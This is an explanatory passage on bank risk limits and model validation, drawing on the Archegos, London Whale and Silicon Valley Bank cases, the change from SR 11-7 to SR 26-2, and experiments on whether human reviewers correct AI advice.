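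Archegos invested the fortune of one man, Bill Hwang. It bet on share prices through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on a share and Archegos paid the bank any losses. Archegos also had to post collateral, called margin, to protect the bank in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019 the bank cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of 20% of their value to 7.5%. The margin was a fixed sum, so it became a smaller percentage of the position as share prices rose. For example, Archegos would post $7.5 million on a $100 million position. If the shares rose by half, Archegos could withdraw the gains, and the bank would hold the same $7.5 million against a $150 million position, a margin of 5%.

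Two teams monitored Archegos. An independent credit risk team set risk limits, which are ceilings on measured risks, and a team within the business was supposed to keep clients within them. Exceeding a limit is a breach, which should trigger action. The credit risk team used two main measures. Potential exposure was a model's estimate of how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, and the scenario measure estimated the loss after a sudden fall in share prices.

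| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was more than ten times its $20 million limit | Credit risk staff asked the business whether it was comfortable with the margin, and it said yes |
| July 2020 | The severe scenario showed a loss of $828 million against a limit of $250 million | The two sides discussed a new way of setting margin, then let the idea drop |
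| August 2020 | Potential exposure was over 25 times its limit | Risk staff opposed further growth at existing margins, but agreed to use a milder scenario |
| September 2020 | The milder scenario still showed nearly twice the permitted loss | An oversight committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline |
| January and February 2021 | The credit risk team downgraded Archegos | The bank raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |
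| March 2021 | Archegos's swaps had reached $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client | The committee decided to ask for $250 million if talks on margin made no progress |

The milder scenario assumed that shares in developed markets would fall by 20% rather than 30%. The business had proposed it, arguing that the shares were easy to sell and that the bank could end the swaps at a day's notice. The bank never used that right, because the business feared losing the client.

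Some risk staff did object. In September 2020 the credit analyst who covered Archegos told a supervisor that the business's own risk team was no longer reliable. Its experienced members had left without adequate replacements. After the team's head died that February, the business gave the job to a salesman who had never worked in risk and had handled the Archegos account for years. The analyst's supervisor agreed, but more senior risk officers gave them little support.

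In February 2021 the credit risk team wanted another $1 billion of margin from Archegos. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It asked Archegos for $750 million and got $500 million, mostly by reclassifying money that Archegos already held at the bank. That month the head of the business's risk team learned that the rules used for Archegos's other account would require an extra $3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that the credit risk team ever received this figure. The head of the business's risk team had an analyst design a more lenient scheme, which would have required about $1.3 billion, but Archegos ignored the proposal. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its gains, with approval from both teams, and Archegos defaulted a week later.

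The credit risk team was not fully independent of the business. It could see only the client's total holdings and had to ask the business to run special scenarios. A new method for calculating potential exposure, introduced in January 2020, gave such erratic results that both teams discounted it, so a real warning looked like another fault in the model. The credit risk team had also adopted the business's view of the client. When it supported a temporary increase in one limit, it warned that a sudden rise in margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship".

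Staff shortages made objections harder to sustain. Of the 94 managing directors in the bank's risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, most involuntarily. One analyst in the business's risk team had about 100 clients to watch. The team had also identified a software fix, costing about $150,000, that would have recalculated margin as share prices rose, if clients agreed. The business did not fund it.

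The warnings stopped at the oversight committee, although its members included the investment bank's chief risk officer. The chief risk officer of the whole group recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March, two days before the default. Until that officer knew of the problem, their rank and access to the board could not help.

The investigators declined to estimate how much earlier action would have saved, and thought that Archegos had probably deceived the bank about the extent of its positions. They worked for the bank's board, which may have influenced how they divided the blame. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, the bank later dismissed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million of pay, a little over 1% of the loss.

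The bank also set strict time limits for correcting breaches. Before that, a breach had consequences only if someone insisted on them, and the people who insisted were junior. A lender using a scoring tool can make the consequence automatic, so that anyone who opposes it has to argue against it. At the invented bank, the board could set a limit on the default rate among loans just above the cut-off. If the rate exceeded the limit for two months, the cut-off would automatically rise to 640, and the head of consumer lending would have to persuade the chief risk officer to lower it again.

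## Challenging a model before and after approval

A default-rate limit that automatically raises the cut-off when breached works only if nobody can change how the bank measures defaults. Suppose the limit is 8%, the bank counts a loan as a default once it is 90 days late, and 9 of every 100 loans just above the cut-off are that late. The head of consumer lending could ask the modelling team to count a loan as a default only after 120 days. If 6 of the 100 are that late, the measured default rate falls to 6%, within the limit, although the borrowers are no better at repaying.

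Model validation is meant to prevent this. Validators check whether a model suits its purpose, where it fails and whether changes improve it. For 15 years the main American text on the subject was SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, published a parallel version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. In April 2026 all three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

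Both texts are built around effective challenge, which means criticism of a model by people able, motivated and powerful enough to get it changed.

### The steps of validation

Validators begin with the model's purpose. The invented bank might have built its scorecard to predict whether salaried customers would default on a personal loan within a year. If the bank now uses it for five-year van loans to self-employed tradespeople, the scores may be misleading even though the arithmetic is correct. A written statement of purpose lets a validator object when the lending business wants to use the scorecard for something new.

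Next, validators compare the loans that the team used to build the scorecard with the applications it now scores. If brokers supplied 5% of the old loans but supply 40% of today's applications, the old loans provide little evidence of how broker-entered incomes relate to default. Validators also need to know who entered the figures, because manipulated figures can distort a model during development.

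Validators then test the assumptions by changing one input at a time. If each extra $1,000 of income adds two points to the score, the broker's $35,000 overstatement of the electrician's income raised the score by 70 points, from 585 to 655. With a cut-off of 620, that unchecked entry changed the decision from "reject" to "approve". A validator who found this before launch could have asked the bank to verify every self-employed applicant's income.

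Under the FDIC text, a model's validators should generally have no part in building or using it and no stake in whether it passes. Developers may run some tests, but an independent person has to review their work critically and do further work of their own. The tests should cover extreme inputs and loans the developers did not use, and should compare the model with another, such as a credit bureau's score. Agreement between two models is only mildly reassuring, since both may rely on the same faulty records.

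If the tests reveal a weakness, validators can limit how the bank uses the model. They might approve the scorecard for salaried applicants but require a credit officer to review every self-employed applicant. The bank should build such a limit into its lending system, because busy staff can overlook a restriction that appears only in a validation report. If the model has serious faults that its developers cannot fix, validators should reject it.

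After launch, validators have to approve material changes. The 2011 guidance called for controls that let only approved people change the code and that log every change. It also recommended running the old and new versions in parallel and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one.

The last step, comparing predictions with outcomes, continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Suppose the scorecard predicts 30 defaults among 1,000 borrowers. If defaults are independent, chance alone would usually produce between 20 and 40, so the bank has little reason for concern at 36 but should look for an explanation at 45. In practice the range is wider, because many borrowers get into trouble at once when the economy weakens. The model probably also needs revision if officers often override the tool's recommendations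 and turn out to be right.

### How the 2011 and 2026 guidance differ

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and organisational standing and influence |
| Quality of validation | Shown by critical review from objective, knowledgeable people and by what the bank does about their findings | Depends on the rigour of the review and not on how the bank organises its risk function |
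| Use before validation | Possible if a lack of data or a similar obstacle prevents validation, with warnings and other controls | Possible in certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need, with warnings and other controls |
| Review after launch | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Banks concerned | All those the Fed supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets |
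| Spreadsheets | Those that produce estimates are "particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet is not a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| If a bank does not comply | Supervisors expected banks' policies to be consistent with the guidance | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance itself |

The three conditions in SR 11-7 correspond closely to motive, means and power. SR 26-2 keeps the second and third but replaces the first, incentives, with independence. A validator who reports to the chief risk officer is independent of the lending business. But if the validator's bonus depends on completing 20 reviews a year, approving a model is easier than rejecting it and spending weeks in a dispute with its developers. The 2011 guidance suggested that banks tie validators' pay and evaluations to the quality and critical independence of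 their reviews. In 2026 the agencies still mentioned misaligned incentives between developers and validators, but as an example of a conflict of interest.

SR 11-7 also noted that people who use a model tend to challenge it when a result hurts their own performance figures or pay, and are less likely to do so when an error helps them. The head of lending will therefore question a scorecard that rejects too many applicants much sooner than one that approves too many.

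The change on organisational structure is smaller than it appears, because the agencies had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and that supervisors should judge it "by actions and outcomes". Under either text, the best evidence that validators have influence is a list of models the bank changed, restricted or withdrew because a validator objected.

The narrower definition of a model in SR 26-2 has larger practical consequences. It covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The Robodebt scheme's averaging of annual income would probably not count as a model, and neither would many referral rules. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers could test its scorecard thoroughly and never examine the rule that determines which applicants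 a credit officer sees.

A machine-learning credit score is still covered, but an AI agent that reads the electrician's tax return and drafts a recommendation is not. The agencies explained that generative and agentic AI were "novel and rapidly evolving", and left each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management.

### The case for and against the change

The agencies presented the new guidance as the product of 15 years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry. Its main advantage is flexibility, because a validator who no longer has to review 300 minor models every year can spend more time on the ten used to decide who gets a loan. Generative AI also fits poorly into the old scheme. Validators can inspect a scorecard's 15 variables and ask for the reasoning behind each, but they can't do that with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

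The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts part of this case. It says the old guidance suited language models poorly and created uncertainty that slowed their careful use. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the new guidance for making room for responsible innovation.

The article objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several AI agents work in a chain, it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. The article predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents. It also points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it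 was labelled guidance.

That prediction may prove right, but a departure from the guidance is no longer enough for an examiner to act on. The agencies kept the power to act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices, and an examiner would have to show that one of these happened.

The loss matters most to validators inside the bank. When the head of lending wanted to launch an unvalidated model, a validator could once reply that the bank's supervisor would criticise it. Without that argument, the validator depends more on the support of the chief risk officer and the board. How much influence validators have lost depends on whether their banks took the old guidance seriously, and at least one of the largest banks did not.

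### Value at risk

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades whose risk it measured partly by value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 95% confidence means a bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 20.

One simple way to calculate it assumes that daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero:

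VaR = 1.645 × standard deviation of daily gains and losses

If the standard deviation is $6 million, VaR is about $9.9 million, just within a $10 million limit. If a new model puts the standard deviation at $3 million, VaR falls to $4.9 million. The traders can then double their positions without breaching the limit.

VaR also doesn't measure how bad the worst days will be. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of $10 million, yet one loses $12 million on a typical bad day and the other loses $300 million. The bell curve makes this worse because extreme losses on credit derivatives are more common than it predicts, as Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* explained. Ina Drew, who ran the division responsible for JPMorgan's losses, described one day's loss as an eight-standard-deviation event. On a bell curve, a loss that large should occur once in several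 trillion years, so the model was probably wrong.

### The London Whale

The trades became known as the "whale trades" because of their size. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined them in a bipartisan staff report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Its chairman, Carl Levin, summarised the findings in a letter to regulators, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2012). The year on the letter is wrong, since it refers to a hearing in March 2013. Levin was arguing for stricter capital rules and chose examples that supported them, but most of his account comes from the bank's emails and an OCC examination.

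Drew's division, the Chief Investment Office, invested deposits that the bank did not need for other purposes. Its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, bets on whether companies would remain creditworthy. Between January and March 2012, they increased the portfolio's notional value, the face value of its contracts, from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

The portfolio's growth began with an instruction from senior managers in late 2011 to cut the division's risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier assets more weight and determines how much capital a bank needs. The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost between $400 million and $516 million. Drew asked whether they could avoid a "fire sale". Instead of selling, they decided to buy new positions meant to offset the old ones.

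In December 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, a senior manager of the traders, proposed cutting risk-weighted assets by about $7 billion through changes to three models and by only $2 billion through changes to the portfolio itself. That summer he had asked an analyst, Patrick Hagan, to develop a VaR model that would produce lower figures. Hagan later said there had been pressure to finish the version for daily use quickly, and it took two months.

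In January 2012 the division exceeded its own VaR limit and the limit for the whole bank for four days in a row. Staff hurried the new model through approval, and one email included an estimate that it would cut the division's VaR on these trades by 44%. The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, approved it although they still had questions about how it worked and how staff would run it. The new model halved VaR on its first day. The traders went on buying, and the division did not breach its VaR limit again, although the larger portfolio would have exceeded both limits under the old model.

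The people who wanted the change had a serious argument. According to Hagan, the old model was designed so that losses would exceed VaR on at least five days in 100, but they had not done so once in the previous year. If days were independent, the chance of that over 250 trading days would be about three in a million. Even allowing for a calm year, this suggests that the old model overstated everyday risk. That was a good reason to investigate it, but not evidence that the new model was accurate.

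The new model was badly built. Staff copied trading data into spreadsheets by hand and made mistakes, and repeated corrections to the formulas created new problems. The model also contained a component that neither the validators nor regulators had tested. In May the bank returned to the old model, and the division's VaR nearly doubled.

One wrong formula in a spreadsheet can halve a measure of risk. Suppose an analyst wants to express the change in an interest rate as a fraction of its average level, and the rate moves from 4% to 6%:

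Correct: (6 − 4) ÷ average of 6 and 4 = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4

Wrong: (6 − 4) ÷ sum of 6 and 4 = 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so this mistake halves every movement in the data. If VaR is proportional to those movements, it also falls by half. The output doesn't look strange, and the lower figure is what the traders hoped for. A validator would find the error in minutes by working one row by hand. SR 26-2 would still cover the VaR model as a whole, but a bank might wrongly decide that a small spreadsheet feeding it is simple arithmetic and needs no validation.

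As well as the VaR warning, there was one from another model. At the end of February, it estimated that the division could lose $6.3 billion in a year of severe market stress, more than four times its estimate less than seven weeks earlier. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the division, called the new figure "garbage". The head of the team that had built the model replied that the division had added $33 billion of credit derivatives in that time. Weiland later testified that the figure had proved accurate. That slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because it estimated a loss that the division had only a 1% chance of exceeding, not the loss it should expect. But the model correctly showed a sharp rise in risk before the large purchases of late March, which added heavily to the losses.

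The bank had five risk limits and warning thresholds for the portfolio, and the traders exceeded all of them in the first quarter of 2012. There were six breaches in the last quarter of 2011, 170 in the next quarter and 160 in April alone. The portfolio's sensitivity to changes in credit prices stayed above its limit for 71 trading days and ended more than 1,000% over it. Drew wrote, "I have no memory of this limit", and called it outdated. Weiland told an OCC examiner in April that the bank would replace it with "something more sensible and granular". No risk manager investigated why the breaches were accumulating.

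Drew stopped the trading on 23 March, but the existing positions continued to lose money. The bank later found that its traders had valued positions too favourably, understating their first-quarter losses by $660 million.

OCC examiners later reviewed JPMorgan's VaR models and found 40 in use that the Model Review Group had rejected. For another model, developers did not give the group the documents it asked for, and the division used the model for several years without approval. The group did not report this to senior management. In other cases it approved models despite finding significant faults. The OCC attributed this to the group's "lack of stature" within the bank. Some validators knew enough to find the faults but could not get anyone to act on them.

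SR 11-7 had been in force for about nine months when JPMorgan adopted the new VaR model, but the prospect of supervisory criticism did not give these validators the influence they needed. The bank had not submitted the model for approval, and the OCC did not notice the change when it happened. The old guidance did not prevent the losses, but it made it easier for the OCC to force corrections afterwards. Examiners used it as a standard and concluded that the bank's validators could not provide effective challenge. The OCC also made JPMorgan recalculate and increase its risk-weighted assets.

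### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, held large amounts of long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review that April found that the bank's model had shown too much interest rate risk in 2022. The bank responded by changing the model's assumptions so that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk without changing what the bank owned.

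An invented bank with $100 billion of bonds and $90 billion of deposits can illustrate the effect. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about 5% of their value, or $5 billion. Cheap deposits become more valuable to the bank at the same time, because replacing them would cost more. The gain depends on how long they stay:

| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Net loss |
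|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 4 years | $5 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

With a limit of $2 billion, assuming that deposits stay longer ends the breach. That assumption may even be reasonable if depositors have been loyal for a decade. But the model is meant to cover periods when rates rise and other banks offer more, which is when depositors are most likely to leave.

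The review also found that the bank had no chief risk officer for several months of 2022, and that senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. People who had reason to prefer the lower figure therefore faced less resistance than usual.

A separate review that September by the Fed's independent inspector general put more weight on the bank's rapid growth and its dependence on technology firms and their investors, whose deposits were mostly too large to be fully insured. If that is right, an honestly run interest rate model would have helped, but the bank would still have been vulnerable to a run. The two explanations are compatible, but the second makes it less likely that a validator could have saved the bank.

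### Rules for changing a model

Anyone who uses or checks a model should be able to request a change, since loan officers may notice a fault before the modelling team does. The request should state how the change will affect measured risk, the bank's capital requirement and the bonuses of the people who want it. It should also state how close the relevant measure is to its limit. At JPMorgan, Hagan's written summary called the new VaR model "conservative" and did not mention the aim of lowering VaR. If the request had stated both the expected 44% reduction and the current breach, the validators would have had an obvious reason to take longer.

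The person who approves a change should not report to the business that benefits from it or earn more when that business does well. A validator can approve minor changes alone. If a change would move measured risk by more than, say, 10%, the chief risk officer should approve it and inform the board's risk committee. The bank also has to make sure that only approved models run on its computers, or it may end up like JPMorgan, with 40 rejected models in use. The simplest method is a technical lock that prevents staff from installing a new version until the validator releases it.

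Before approval, the bank should run both versions side by side. For VaR this can be quick. Over 60 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate 95% VaR about three times. If the new model's figure is half what it should be and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it about 12 times, which would hardly ever happen by chance with an accurate model. Validators can get a first answer even sooner by applying the new model to last year's trades. A scorecard takes longer to test because borrowers need time to default, but the bank can score past borrowers with both versions and compare the scores with how they repaid.

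A bank that buys its tools may not control when they change. The supplier of an AI agent might replace the language model inside it overnight, and the agent might then stop flagging mismatches between a broker's form and a tax return. The bank can ask the supplier to keep the old version available until validators have tested the new one on a fixed set of past applications, including some with known errors. If the supplier refuses, the bank should run the same test every day and be ready to switch the agent off.

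Changes to a model during a breach need stricter treatment, even when the people proposing them are honest, because staff look for faults in a model when they dislike its results. Suppose five faults each raise measured risk by 4% of the true figure and five others each lower it by 4%, so the total is correct. A breach gives traders a reason to search for the first five. If they find and fix all of them, every correction is valid, but the model then understates risk by 20%. Only someone with no interest in ending the breach is likely to search for the other five.

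When a business has breached its risk limit, no model change that lowers its measured risk should take effect until someone outside the business and the modelling team has reviewed it. The reviewer could be a validator from another division, an outside firm or, for a model that affects capital, the supervisor. In the letter for the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Levin similarly proposed that regulators essentially bar unconventional techniques until a bank demonstrated that they were at least as accurate as the ones they replaced. SR 26-2, by contrast, accepts an urgent business need as a possible reason to use a model before validation, and a business that has breached its limit will nearly always have such a need.

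Under this rule, a bank whose old model exaggerates risk may sell good positions or turn away good borrowers while it waits for the review. A review deadline of perhaps 30 days would reduce the damage. Managers who cannot wait can ask the board to raise the risk limit for a fixed period, which at least makes the directors decide openly to accept more risk. Changes that raise measured risk can take effect at once, as long as validators check them soon afterwards.

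At the invented bank, the head of consumer lending could still propose counting defaults after 120 days. The cut-off would stay at 640 while the reviewer checked how many borrowers who were 90 days late eventually repaid.

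## Testing whether human reviewers correct the tool's errors

Validators test a credit scorecard on many cases at once, so it can pass every test and still be wrong about an individual applicant. Banks rely on credit officers to catch such errors, and laws that require human oversight assume that human reviewers can. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments and, in one American county, by studying how staff reacted when a tool displayed wrong scores.

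Reviewers can accept a tool's bad advice, which is called automation bias, or disregard its advice even when it is better than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. A bank can have both problems at once if its officers follow the tool on files it gets wrong and overrule it on files it gets right.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green concluded that the vast majority of research found people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. Green also argued that requiring oversight can do harm by giving agencies false confidence in a tool and making suppliers and policymakers less accountable for its errors.

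*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites older studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on a tool, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced this automation bias. But much of that research concerned aircraft cockpits, where a pilot can often check at once whether a warning is false. A credit officer has to predict what a borrower will do over several years.

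### The European Commission's experiment

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's research service recruited 1,411 professionals in hiring and bank lending in Italy and Germany and asked them to choose between pairs of applicants. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

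The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks that February. The first task, which stood for performance in a job, was to add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They got 61 right on average. The second task stood for reliability as a borrower. They decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, that would grow to 300 points. They could repay anything from 0 to 300 points, and repaid 108 on average.

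The researchers used these results to train two versions of an AI tool for each sector. The "generic" version used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Each professional then judged 12 pairs of applicants. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair tool and 477 had the generic one. Most pairs differed in either gender or nationality. The tool graded each characteristic and gave each applicant an overall grade, as in this example from the generic version:

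| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male (++) | Female (−−) |
| Age | 18–34 (+) | 35–54 (=) |
| Nationality | German (+) | Italian (−) |
| Education | Middle (=) | Low (=) |
| Income | High (++) | High (++) |
| Interview | Low (−) | Low (−) |
| Overall grade | + | − |

The researchers told people with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate by gender and nationality, and told those with the fair tool that relying on it would not. Everyone could ignore the grades.

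### How much the advice mattered

The Commission's researchers have given different accounts of how overseers responded to this advice. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) said overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, said overseers followed it in 55% of cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) said they were equally likely to follow advice from either tool.

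The published paper reconciles these statements. The 55% is about how often participants chose the better-graded applicant when the overall grades were two levels apart, the widest gap in the experiment. Choosing at random would have produced 50%, so even at this gap the advice had only a small effect. The result is what one would expect if participants followed the advice in one choice in ten and chose at random in the rest (10% + 90% ÷ 2 = 55%). The effect was about the same for both tools.

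The effect was small, but it still changed who got jobs and loans. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when two applicants were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared with the fair tool and, according to the paper, became a bias against women with the generic tool. The detailed analysis in the full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, is less clear-cut. Male participants became biased against women, but the shift among female participants was weaker, and the tool's gender grades had only a marginal influence.

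The results for nationality are firmer. Without AI, participants overall slightly favoured German applicants, although the Italian participants did not. Participants did not correct the generic tool's bias. The tool made everyone less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among the Italian participants. The fair tool did not remove the German participants' preference for German applicants.

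Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether an unbiased tool could help a biased person discriminate more consistently, and found no evidence that it did. Suppose an employer will accept slightly lower output to hire a man. A tool correctly rates a woman at 7 and a man at 6, and the employer hires the man because the gap is small. Without the tool, the employer might have misjudged them as 8 and 5 and hired the woman. In the experiment, however, participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair tool, the generic tool and no tool.

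### What the payments rewarded

The researchers paid each professional a fixed fee plus an amount that depended on one of the applicants they had chosen. Hiring professionals received 4 points for each sum that applicant got right, minus a wage of 100 points. An applicant with 60 correct sums earned them 140 points, or about €6. Banking professionals received whatever the applicant repaid.

Following the tool would have earned them more than their own choices did:

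| Sector and tool | Result from the applicants they chose | Result from the applicants the tool recommended | Average gain from following the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, generic | 109.8 points | 119.8 points | €0.43 |
| Banking, fair | 107.2 points | 114.9 points | €0.33 |
| Hiring, generic | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums | €0.84 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums | €0.22 |

The payments gave participants no reason to correct discrimination. Participants who rejected the generic tool's advice because it favoured men would have earned less on average. In hiring, the discriminatory advice was worth nearly four times as much as the fair advice. A bank creates a similar conflict if it pays credit officers only for loans that borrowers repay, because an unlawful recommendation can be profitable.

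This difference in value probably did not drive the results. Participants rated the two tools as about equally accurate and were no more likely to follow the generic one. They also rated the generic tool as no less fair, although the researchers had warned them about it.

The generic tool's advantage may also be overstated. It correctly classified 91.7% of applicants in banking, against 84.5% for the fair version, with almost the same gap in hiring. But the models only had to predict whether someone would be in the top 30%, so a rule that rejected everyone would have been right 70% of the time. The researchers did not keep a separate group for a final test. The applicants in the experiment came from the group whose results had trained the models, so advice about people outside that group might have been less useful.

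Participants could not have earned much more by working harder. They saw at most six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic tool also had, and facts such as age and income reveal little about how fast someone adds. Without AI, they chose no better than chance. Pay for performance did not make these professionals good overseers, but since everyone had the same kind of pay, the experiment cannot show what another scheme would have done. A direct test would pay one group for performance alone and another for performance plus a bonus for avoiding discriminatory choices.

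### Interviews with 13 volunteers

The 2025 summary from the EU Policy Lab also reported that professionals often put company interests above fairness. This finding came from interviews with 13 volunteers, seven of whom later joined group discussions. One interviewee from the financial sector said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others said they would follow their employer's policy on whom to favour.

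These interviews help explain how a reviewer might think, but they are weak evidence about professionals in general because the interviewees volunteered to spend more time discussing AI with researchers. It is also unclear who was interviewed, because one table in the full report lists four Germans, all in human resources, and another lists five, all in finance.

In the main survey, by contrast, participants leaned slightly towards fairness. All 1,411 rated whether choosing the best performers or giving everyone a fair chance had mattered more to them, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.7. But participants' accounts of themselves were not reliable either. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it.

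The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a tool and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Credit officers lack the same feedback if they never hear which loans defaulted.

### Experiments that varied reviewers' pay

Two more recent experiments compared different kinds of pay. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, began with a model of a reviewer who can either accept a tool's advice or work out the answer independently. A correct decision earns the reviewer γ, a wrong one costs β, and working independently takes effort worth λ. If the tool is right with probability P(tool) and the reviewer with probability P(reviewer), a self-interested reviewer accepts the advice when:

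P(tool) ≥ P(reviewer) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a credit officer who checks the bank statements is right 90% of the time and the tool is right 80% of the time. The officer gains $5 from a correct decision and loses $5 from a wrong one, a difference of $10, and checking takes effort worth $2. The officer then does better by accepting the tool's advice without checking whenever the tool's accuracy is above 0.90 − 2 ÷ 10 = 0.70. The tool is right 80% of the time, so the officer accepts its advice, even though checking would make the decision more accurate. The officer may do this knowing how accurate the tool is, without trusting it too much.

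A bank could raise the stakes. If a decision were worth $20 either way, the threshold would rise to 0.85 and the officer would check the file. The bank could instead pay a bonus for correct independent decisions. In this example, a bonus of about $2.22 ($2 ÷ 0.90) would just offset the cost of the effort.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for answering independently of an AI on 180 people, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's label or choose their own from 16 options. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had answered independently. A third earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence for correct independent answers on photographs where the AI was unsure.

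| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer independently but gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers, photographs where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but barely changed overall accuracy. Many people with the flat bonus collected it by clicking the option to answer independently and then entering the AI's label. Some of these matches were honest, since a person who answers correctly will match the AI whenever it is also correct, but participants also admitted to doing it for the money. A bank that paid officers for each "independent review" could expect some of them to agree with the score without reviewing the file.

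The accuracy results are less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. With 60 people in each group, a gain of one percentage point could easily be chance. A gain that size is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and detecting it reliably would usually take around 1,600 people per group. They report it as highly significant, but their test gave more weight to participants with more precise results and seems to have counted the weights as extra observations. Even the larger gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI would be uncertain under an ordinary test. The fall in reliance is large enough to be convincing whichever test is used.

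The targeted bonus also depends on the tool reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A scorecard given a false income may produce a score with high confidence, so the officer would earn no bonus for checking the electrician's file. People with the targeted bonus reported more mental effort and completed fewer photographs than the other groups.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied a task closer to office work in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, paid people to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were true. Some worked alone, while others saw material from an AI fact-checker. The researchers offered people in some groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay for completing at least six ratings with at least 80% accuracy.

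The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. People working alone were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it. Those who saw the AI's search results and selected evidence were 73.3% accurate without it and 72.4% accurate with it. Even when offered the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

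The bonus did seem to make people spend more time on each sentence. It was also linked to higher accuracy among people working alone on sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), though this difference only just reached statistical significance. Pay may therefore have helped people think harder about difficult sentences, but not enough to make them reject a wrong AI verdict that came with an explanation. The 80% target may also have weakened the bonus's effect, because some people may have thought they couldn't reach it and others may have expected to reach it anyway.

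In both experiments, money changed how people worked more easily than it changed how often they were right. The results differed on whether money reduced reliance on AI, probably because the experiments rewarded different things. Holstein and colleagues paid people for working without the AI's answer, while Jain and colleagues paid for accuracy, which people could also try to achieve by trusting the AI. Neither experiment made anyone explain a decision to a manager or an affected customer, so they provide little evidence about accountability.

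### Child-welfare staff who rejected wrong scores

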